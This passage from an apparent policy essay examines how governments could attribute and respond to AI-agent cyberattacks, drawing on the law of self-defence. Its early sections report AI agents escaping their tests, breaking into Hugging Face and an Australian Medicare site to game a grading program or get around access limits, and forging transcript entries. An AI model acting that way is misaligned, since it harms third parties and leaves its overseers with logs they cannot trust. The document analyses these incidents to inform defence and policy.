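- 20 July: OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own attack, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.
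- 21 July: OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted that its models were responsible.
- 26 August: OpenAI published its technical report, and outside investigators published theirs.

The agents followed requests and assignments from one another, which was the closest thing to a hijack. No hostile outsider was involved. Nobody had stolen, jailbroken or secretly retrained the models, and no intruder had planted instructions for the agents to read.

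OpenAI had better evidence than anyone else but didn't recognise its own agents in the news. Willison's favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), his summary of a talk by OpenAI, is the call about the credentials. If a government had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether it was behind the attack, OpenAI could have sincerely said no and been wrong. This was partly because different people in the company knew different things. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were escaping from their tests. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't understand in early July what the agents' notes meant.

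### What a rival government could have concluded on 16 July

Suppose a foreign government read Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July and worried that its own networks might be next. The disclosure described a swarm of agents that had carried out many thousands of actions from short-lived machines, with some decoy activity mixed in. Hugging Face didn't know which model the agents used, and suggested either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight model. Both guesses were reasonable but wrong, because the models' developer was running them itself with reduced safeguards.

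The government could have concluded that capable AI agents were breaking into well-known companies and that it should check its own defences, but not that any particular state or company had ordered the attack.

Tracing the traffic could have led a government to the wrong target. The agents had sent much of it through an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, was running on Modal's machines. They also used public websites for sharing text and taking screenshots. A government that struck the apparent source might have hit Modal's customer, another victim of the agents.

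Hugging Face's investigators had a better clue. On 20 July they told OpenAI that the name of its package server had appeared in their investigation. A government with only that clue might have inferred that OpenAI was attacking people, which would have been right about the source but wrong about the intention. It might instead have inferred a textbook compromise, in which a hostile intelligence service had broken into OpenAI and was using its machines as cover, but there had been no break-in.

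A strike on 16 July would also have come three days too late to protect Hugging Face. Some danger remained, because on 19 July agents running on a different experimental model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain control of OpenAI's package server. But OpenAI stopped the tests within about a day of the alert.

Governments now have more reason to suspect an accident. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But hostile governments also know about these incidents, and could now plausibly claim that a deliberate act was an accident.

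### What took hours and what took weeks

Hugging Face had AI models read a log of more than 17,000 events, and within hours it had worked out most of what the attackers did. It first tried leading hosted models, but their filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Southmark would need a model like that ready before an attack.

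Identifying the attacker took until 20 July, and succeeded only because the victim and the owner, two companies on good terms, compared credentials. But if Southmark's grid operator found a list of stolen passwords, it might hesitate to send the list to Norland.

The agents' motive took longer still to work out. OpenAI's first statement said the agents wanted the solutions to the test. Hugging Face's investigators thought so too, in a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Three outside investigators reached a different view after six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains that many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they wanted to trick the program that marked the test. They seem to have attacked Hugging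 Face mainly to learn how that program worked. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

The agent's motive could determine whether Southmark should consider force at all. An agent looking for exam answers and one preparing a blackout may both begin by stealing passwords and exploring the network. One of Hugging Face's investigators told Fortune (2026) that the agent he investigated "wasn't trying to break things", but he said this after the company had reconstructed the agent's actions.

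The investigation also shows how hard such evidence is to interpret. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits to analyse them. They had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but couldn't rule it out. They couldn't question the other model, which had done most of the hacking, because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

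Some of the records were also false. The agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained such faked entries. The fakes that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents were trying to deceive the marking program, not people. But an intruder who controlled one of Norland's agents might use the same method to plant a false story in Norland's logs. The company could then hand over its records in good faith and still mislead anyone who relied on them.

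Wijk and colleagues depended on OpenAI for nearly all their evidence. OpenAI set the period they examined and could remove confidential information from their report, though they say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. METR now wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. Norland would find it much harder to give Southmark that kind of access, because Southmark might want its own copy of the model.

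Even an honest owner's account can change. On 21 July OpenAI described the more capable of the two models as "pre-release". A week later it said the model was a research prototype it had never planned to release. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that such corrections aren't failures if the company dates them openly, because readers can then see what it knew and when. That is fair, but a government that had acted on the first version couldn't undo what it had done.

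### Incidents that came to light months later

Hugging Face at least noticed the break-in. The Australian government didn't notice when an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent was researching public spending on medicine and found a way around the site's restrictions when it couldn't get some of the information it was looking for.

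This happened on 18 June 2026. According to TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* (2026), OpenAI discovered it 54 days later, on 11 August, and told the agency that runs the site on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in. OpenAI had told no one in the Australian government before then. It sent the notice to a general mailbox, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports, and the agency took five more days to alert the government's cyber security specialists. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he says the investigation will also examine why the government's own systems missed it.

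The damage was slight. The agent had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Albanese also mentioned three other public bodies whose websites the agents might have affected, so for a while a government with its own signals intelligence agency didn't know how many of its websites an AI had broken into. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that his deputy later described the agents' contact with those three bodies' websites as entirely normal.

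Other developers have had similar delays. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, in incidents going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A breach by Google's Gemini model in May was not publicly confirmed until September.

These intrusions were all quiet and did little visible harm. If an agent blacked out a city, Southmark would know within seconds, and Norland's company would presumably search its records that night instead of waiting for a routine review. The long delays in these cases are more relevant to the stage before an attack, when an agent is mapping the grid and copying passwords, which is also when Southmark would have to act to prevent the blackout. Some of the delay is avoidable. OpenAI took 30 days to report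 the Medicare breach for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the forensics, and an agreed channel for warnings could shorten such a delay.

### Who gains from a false account

So far the owners have mostly been slow and confused. In a conflict, some of the parties would also have reasons to lie.

An intruder could try to provoke Southmark into attacking Norland without stealing anything valuable. It could hijack one minor agent, have it probe Southmark's grid from a Norland address, and leak to Southmark's spies a forged plan for a much larger attack. Southmark would find evidence of a real intrusion and a real hijack, but the larger attack, which would seem to justify force, would be invented.

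Norland has the opposite incentive. If Southmark caught an attack that Norland had ordered, Norland's obvious defence would be to blame a hijacker or a test that went wrong. Norland could also arrange an accident by giving very persistent agents an impossible task, a weak barrier and a network from which they could reach Southmark's. The transcripts would contain no order to attack because nobody had given one. Nothing in either report suggests that OpenAI did this, but its mistake shows what such an accident could look like.

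But if Norland blamed a hijacker, it would be admitting that it couldn't control its own system, and Southmark could reasonably ask it to switch the agents off and share the records. Norland's story becomes more believable if it does both within hours. Southmark should be suspicious if Norland asks for sympathy but keeps the agents running.

Southmark itself may be lying. A government that had long wanted to cripple Norland's AI could announce that an intruder had taken it over and say the evidence was too secret to publish. Norland would struggle to disprove this, because the company might have to open its weights and logs to a rival to show that nobody had altered the model, and it could never prove that nobody had a stolen copy. Other countries could judge the claim partly by what Southmark did first. If Southmark really feared an intruder, it would normally want the company to know and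 would welcome a repair, unless it had reason to think a warning would reach the intruder. A government looking for an excuse would prefer the problem to remain.

### How doubt weakens the case for a strike

In the decision model, halving Southmark's confidence in the report halves the harm it can expect a strike to avert, but the strike's downsides stay the same. In the earlier example of a theft in which a strike would find most of the copies, the strike was worthwhile when Southmark was 80 per cent sure of the report, but it stops being worthwhile below about 46 per cent.

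The decision to strike should depend on how likely the specific explanation behind it is. Suppose Southmark is 90 per cent sure that some version of the Norland model attacked it: 40 per cent for a stolen copy, 30 for a hijack and 20 for an accident. Bombing the thief's computers helps only if there is a thief, and a 40 per cent chance of that is too low to make the strike worthwhile. Officials who gave their leaders the 90 per cent figure would mislead them, because it includes the chances of a hijack and an accident.

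More evidence doesn't always help. Suppose Southmark thinks Norland is twice as likely to have ordered an attack as to have been framed for it. Traffic from Norland's servers would appear in both cases, so collecting more of it leaves the odds at two to one. To change the odds, Southmark needs evidence that a forger would find hard to produce, such as records that the company and an outside body have kept separately since before the attack.

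Waiting can help a great deal when the explanation is this uncertain. Between 16 and 20 July, the leading explanations for the Hugging Face attack changed from an unknown party using a jailbroken or open-weight model to an accident at a well-known company. If Southmark expects a blackout tonight, it can't wait four days for that kind of answer, but it can protect its own network without one. Hugging Face closed the weakness, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials before it knew whose agents it was shutting out.

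## What must be tried before force, and what does the law allow?

Southmark can repair its own network without anyone's permission, as Hugging Face did. Legal questions arise once it acts in another country, whether with missiles or hackers, and many of the answers depend on what else it could have done.

### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter bars states from "the threat or use of force" against one another, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can order military action if it judges that measures such as sanctions would be inadequate, but any of its five permanent members can veto this. Article 51 also preserves states' right to defend themselves "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. A state that uses this right must report to the Council immediately.

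The ban on force also covers threats, so it limits what Southmark can say beforehand. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, advised in 1996 that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. Southmark could break the law just by announcing that it would bomb any Norland data centre whose model weights were stolen, even before any theft. A policy of mutual sabotage could be unlawful for the same reason if it relies on threats of bombing.

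Article 33 requires states whose dispute might endanger peace to look for a peaceful solution "first of all", for instance through negotiation, mediation or an enquiry into the facts. Southmark could also take the matter to the Security Council without Norland's agreement.

### The burning of the *Caroline*

The best-known test for acting before an attack comes from a case in which one country destroyed private property in another because hostile people were using it. In December 1837, rebels against British rule in Canada were camped on an island in the Niagara River. *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense* (Waxman, 2018) recounts that sympathetic Americans had been using a steamer, the *Caroline*, to help them, although the United States was officially neutral. One night Canadian militia crossed to the American shore, drove off the crew, set the ship on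 fire and sent it towards Niagara Falls. One American died in the raid.

Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, replied that Britain would have to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means", with no time to deliberate. Even then, Britain could use only as much force as the necessity required, a limit lawyers now call proportionality. Webster said Britain would also have to show that warning the people on board was impossible or useless, that the militia couldn't wait for daylight, and that seizing the ship wouldn't have been enough.

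Southmark would face similar questions about whether it could have warned the company or waited until morning, and whether interrupting the service would have been enough, without destroying the building.

The British envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted the test and claimed that the raid had passed it. The two governments settled the affair in 1842 without agreeing on that point. *The Merits of the Case* notes that opinion at the time often divided along national lines, and quotes a later historian who thought the raid "hardly met" Webster's requirements. Two governments can accept the same rule and still disagree about whether an attack was lawful. After the raid, American newspapers reported 22 deaths when one person had died, and a group of Americans burned a British steamer in revenge.

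The *Caroline*'s crew seem to have known whom they were helping, but the Norland company wants its intruder gone, so Southmark would find it harder to show that a warning was useless. Burning the *Caroline* also ended its supply runs, but a strike might not end the use of stolen weights, which can be in several places at once.

### How close an attack must be

Lawyers disagree about whether a state may use force before it is attacked. Some read Article 51's phrase "if an armed attack occurs" literally, so that a state may use force only once an attack has begun. Others note that the article calls self-defence an "inherent" right, and argue that the Charter preserved an older right to forestall an imminent attack, on roughly the terms Webster set out. The International Court of Justice has twice declined to rule on the question. Green's *Docking the Caroline* notes that some scholars also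 question how relevant the 1837 incident is to modern law.

Under a literal reading, Southmark might have to wait for the blackout. A looser reading lets each government judge for itself how close an attack is, and a government that wants to strike will tend to think it very close. Most lawyers who accept force against an imminent attack still reject it against a danger that may develop later.

In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed sixteen principles for self-defence against armed groups that aren't states. He wanted governments judging whether an attack was imminent to consider how soon it would come, how probable and severe it was, and whether they would get another chance to stop it with less harm to bystanders. They wouldn't need to know exactly where it would happen. If a criminal gang had stolen the Norland weights and was clearly preparing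 a blackout, Southmark might call the attack imminent under these principles without knowing the date.

Wilmshurst and Wood point out in *Self-Defense Against Nonstate Actors* (2017) that Bethlehem published the principles on his own responsibility, to stimulate debate. Akande and Liefländer write in *Clarifying Necessity, Imminence, and Proportionality in the Law of Self-Defense* (2017) that the exact content of all three requirements is somewhat unclear. Another objection is that Bethlehem relied mainly on what a few powerful governments say, partly in private, and that weaker states had little say. This would matter to Norland, which is more likely to have such a rule used against it.

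Some writers would loosen the test further. *Through the Looking Glass, Again*, an article from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy, argues that imminence is relevant to necessity but doesn't replace it. A state might need to act early if its opponent is making itself immune to any later attack. This could apply to a thief who is moving the stolen model into a bunker, but not to Norland, which isn't trying to put anything beyond Southmark's reach. Even against the thief, a strike is hard to call necessary if it would miss the other copies of the model.

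### Why a theft is not an armed attack

In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks. Spying usually falls far below that threshold. All states do it, and international law has no general ban on it in peacetime, although a spy's methods may break other rules.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) applies this to computers. International lawyers convened by a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia wrote it, and it doesn't bind any state. They judged cyber operations by their scale and effects. An operation that kills people or destroys a lot of property can be an armed attack, but they agreed that gathering intelligence and stealing data are not.

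Copying the Norland weights is therefore not an armed attack, and the immediate victim is Norland anyway. Secretly retraining or jailbreaking the model doesn't become one just because it could lead to something worse. If the intruder then used the model to black out Southmark and hospital patients died, the blackout would probably be an armed attack by whoever carried it out.

Most of the Tallinn group also accepted self-defence against an imminent cyberattack. They thought a state could act in its last feasible window of opportunity, once the attacker was clearly committed and the state would lose its chance to defend itself by waiting. Southmark would need evidence that the thief planned an attack, because having the weights doesn't show a commitment to one. It would need this evidence even if it claimed that the window closes when the thief finishes copying the weights, because nobody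 can recall them afterwards.

The group disagreed about operations that stop a computer from working without damaging it. If Southmark's hackers took Norland's service offline for an evening, some lawyers wouldn't call that a use of force. It could still violate Norland's sovereignty, so Southmark would need some other legal justification.

### What Norland owes its neighbours

A state that is a victim can still have duties to other states. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships, although it didn't find that Albania had laid them. The court reasoned that a state may not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights.

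The Tallinn group applied this duty to computers. In its view, a state that knows about a seriously harmful cyber operation from its territory must take feasible steps to end it, but need not monitor every network to look for one. Some governments doubt that the duty binds them in this form.

On this view, Norland breaks no rule just because its company has weak security. Once it knows that hijacked agents are attacking Southmark's grid, it must try to stop them. If a thief is running a stolen copy in another country, Norland can't stop the thief, but it can tell Southmark what the thief took. It probably should, by analogy with Albania's duty to warn ships about the mines in its waters.

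After the explosions, the British navy swept the channel without Albania's permission, partly to collect the mines as evidence. The court ruled that this violated Albanian sovereignty. Southmark would have a similar problem if its hackers broke into the Norland company to inspect the model, even if they found what they were looking for.

Some states claim a right to use force against an armed group in another country if that country is "unwilling or unable" to deal with it. *Self-Defense Against Non-State Actors* reports that some states and commentators have recently accepted this test. The United States, for example, relied on it to justify its air strikes against Islamic State in Syria. Many lawyers reject the test, arguing that the UN Charter contains no such exception and that the test lets the attacking government decide whether the other country has done enough.

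Even if the doctrine is sound, it applies only when Southmark faces an actual or imminent armed attack. Even then, Norland's inability to recall stolen weights is no reason to bomb Norland, because the thief isn't there. If the thief rents computers in another country, Southmark should ask that country to shut them down. If the danger does come from Norland, as with a jailbroken or hijacked model, Norland can usually end it quickly once it knows. Southmark has little basis for calling Norland unwilling before asking it to act.

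### Unlawful acts that the law may excuse

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed its articles on state responsibility in 2001. They deal with two situations in which a state may do something that would otherwise be unlawful.

In the first, the state takes a countermeasure, setting aside one of its own obligations in order to make another state comply with the law. If Norland refused to stop its hijacked agents, Southmark's hackers might briefly disable them. A countermeasure must be proportionate and as reversible as possible, must not involve force, and must end when the other state complies. Southmark must normally offer to negotiate and demand that Norland stop before it acts, though it can take urgent steps to protect its rights.

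A state can take countermeasures only against a state that has itself broken the law. Norland probably hasn't broken the law if it doesn't know about the compromise, but if it ignores Southmark's warning, which is also a request for help, Southmark may gain a legal claim.

The claim against the intruder is also complicated, because if the theft was unlawful, it wronged Norland rather than Southmark. Governments disagree about whether other states may take countermeasures on a victim's behalf. Estonia has argued that they may, while France has rejected the idea. Southmark could have a stronger legal case if Norland asked for its help.

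The second excuse, necessity, doesn't require the other state to have done anything wrong. A state can plead it only if breaking an obligation is the sole way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The state must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state or have contributed to the situation itself, and it may still owe compensation. Most lawyers think necessity can't excuse force against another state, but it might cover a short interruption of Norland's service if nobody in Norland answered calls and a blackout was minutes away.

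The commission's commentary cites Britain's bombing of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, in March 1967. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil after other attempts to deal with it had failed, and no state protested. But the ship was empty and already lost, unlike a working data centre, which has staff inside and hospitals among its customers.

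Hungary was less successful when it pleaded ecological necessity for stopping work on a joint dam project on the Danube. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled against it, partly because the peril was uncertain and partly because Hungary could have dealt with the peril in other ways. The court accepted that a distant peril could count as imminent if it was certain to happen. Stolen weights may remain dangerous for years, but nobody can be certain that the thief will use them.

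So before Southmark can call anything necessary, it has to show why the alternatives would fail.

### Warning a rival

Governments sometimes warn their rivals of attacks. In December 2017 the CIA gave Russia information that helped it prevent an attack in St Petersburg, and Vladimir Putin called Donald Trump to thank him. In March 2024 the United States warned Russia that extremists might attack a concert in Moscow. Putin publicly dismissed such Western warnings as blackmail. Three days later, gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall outside the city.

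Norland might likewise suspect a trick, perhaps one meant to show Southmark how the company investigates a break-in. Norland is more likely to act on a warning it can check for itself.

A more precise warning reveals more about its source. If Southmark names the batch of training data that the intruder poisoned, the intruder may work out which of its own officers talked. Southmark could send the warning through a third country, which takes time, or leave out some details, which makes the warning harder to check.

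In the earlier example of covert fine-tuning, though, telling Norland left Southmark 6 units better off than attacking without a warning, so a warning is still better unless exposing the source would set Southmark back by more than 6 units. By comparison, the strike itself would set it back by only 5. Striking might not protect the source anyway, since the intruder would also wonder how Southmark knew.

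Southmark can also give a private warning based on weaker evidence than it would need for a public accusation, and far weaker evidence than for an attack. Gekker and colleagues write that the United States generally identifies who is behind a major cyber operation, but finds it harder to prove this publicly.

### Asking for a pause and investigating together

Southmark should ask for the smallest step that would end the danger. Norland is more likely to disconnect the model from the power grid overnight than to withdraw it altogether, and more likely to restore an older checkpoint if it can later return to the newer one. Southmark could also offer to pay for the lost business, which would probably be much cheaper than a strike.

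States have also avoided war by investigating an incident together. In October 1904, Russian warships in the North Sea fired on British fishing boats, apparently mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. Many people in Britain wanted war. The two governments instead set up an international commission of naval officers. It reported the following February that no torpedo boats had been there, and Russia paid compensation.

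Southmark and Norland could ask a neutral country to hold copies of the logs and choose the investigators, so that Southmark's engineers never had access to the weights. Such an inquiry can establish whether an attack was an accident, but it is too slow to prevent an imminent blackout. It works best if Norland has already switched off the suspect agents, because Southmark then risks less by waiting.

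Governments need to set up a channel for urgent messages before a crisis. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a series of talks with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange is due by November. Neither government seems to have announced any use of the channel by early October, so there is no record yet to judge it by. It will be useful in an emergency only if the officials who answer can get a company to act the same night. Countries like Norland and Southmark would have to set up their own channel.

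### Penalties for the intruder

Threats do little to make a careful owner safer, but they might deter a thief. Gekker and colleagues want the United States to decide in advance how it would respond to a theft of weights, for example with economic sanctions and diplomatic penalties. They recommend a detailed internal plan, most of it classified, and a shorter public statement that leaves some room for judgement. At present, they argue, adversaries may reasonably think that stealing from private AI companies carries little risk. (The chapter on this proposal labels it tenth in importance, not first.)

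They also warn that if the penalties are too rigid, a government may have to choose between escalating and looking weak. Publicly declaring AI systems to be strategic assets could also advertise their value and vulnerability.

The proposal is meant for a country that owns the models. Norland could declare such penalties itself, but they would probably deter thieves only if Southmark joined in. A thief would then expect sanctions from both rivals for stealing from either one. To show that it was not using the threat against Norland, Southmark could promise to penalize only the intruder.

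Just Security describes how American sanctions could escalate in response to distillation, rather than theft. The first step would restrict exports, including chips, to the companies responsible. The second would stop American cloud providers from renting them computers for training AI, and would freeze the assets of the individuals involved. The third would freeze the assets of the companies themselves. Imposing everything at once would leave the government with no harsher sanctions to threaten.

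At each step, the government would state what would get the sanctions lifted. This is easier for distillation than for stolen weights, because outsiders can see whether the fraudulent accounts have stopped but can't see whether a thief has deleted every copy of the weights. For theft, Southmark and its allies might instead lift sanctions if the thief changes its behavior, such as by stopping attacks on power grids, although that would in effect let the thief keep the model.

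Companies also find ways around sanctions. Some blacklisted Chinese firms set up subsidiaries that the restrictions didn't cover within weeks, and an American official said in February 2026 that the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled chips. A chip ban is unlikely to stop a thief who needs only a few dozen chips. Most countries have no say over who gets advanced chips, so Southmark would have to persuade the few that do. The target may also retaliate, and the main risk raised in Just Security is that China would restrict exports of critical minerals.

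### Restraint and resilience

Sanctions might discourage another theft, but they would not undo the one Southmark has already suffered. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He concedes that they trust each other too little to rely on promises alone, but sees the pledge as a basis for further steps, such as cooperation against terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons.

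Norland and Southmark could adapt the idea to compromises. Southmark might promise not to attack a system whose owner reports a break-in promptly and lets outsiders check the repair. A company would then have a reason to report break-ins instead of hiding them. The promise would be hard to keep in a panic, but Southmark would at least have to explain why it broke its word.

The most important part of Mazarr's plan is resilience, a society's ability to withstand an attack and keep working. He expects AI to create many separate dangers over time, including criminal attacks and accidents, and thinks great powers can't remedy these by attacking each other's AI. His case against early strikes relies heavily on AI advancing gradually, and he might be wrong about that. A theft can also change the danger overnight. But better defences would help Southmark whether the danger grows gradually or suddenly.

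Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Both proposals come from RAND, and Mueller and Mazarr have written together, so neither proposal is independent support for the other.

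Repairing the grid has an advantage over the other options because it protects Southmark whichever way the intruder got in, and it doesn't require Norland's help or proof of who was responsible. Repairs can also reverse the decision model's result. In the model, a strike that would find most of the stolen copies averts an expected loss of 8.6 at a cost of 5. If repairs halved the damage from a blackout, the same strike would avert a loss of only 4.3, which is less than its cost.

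Replacing vulnerable equipment across the country could take years, and the intruder may act before the work is finished. Southmark can do some things much sooner, such as disconnecting critical controls from outside networks, putting engineers back in the substations and testing the hospitals' generators.
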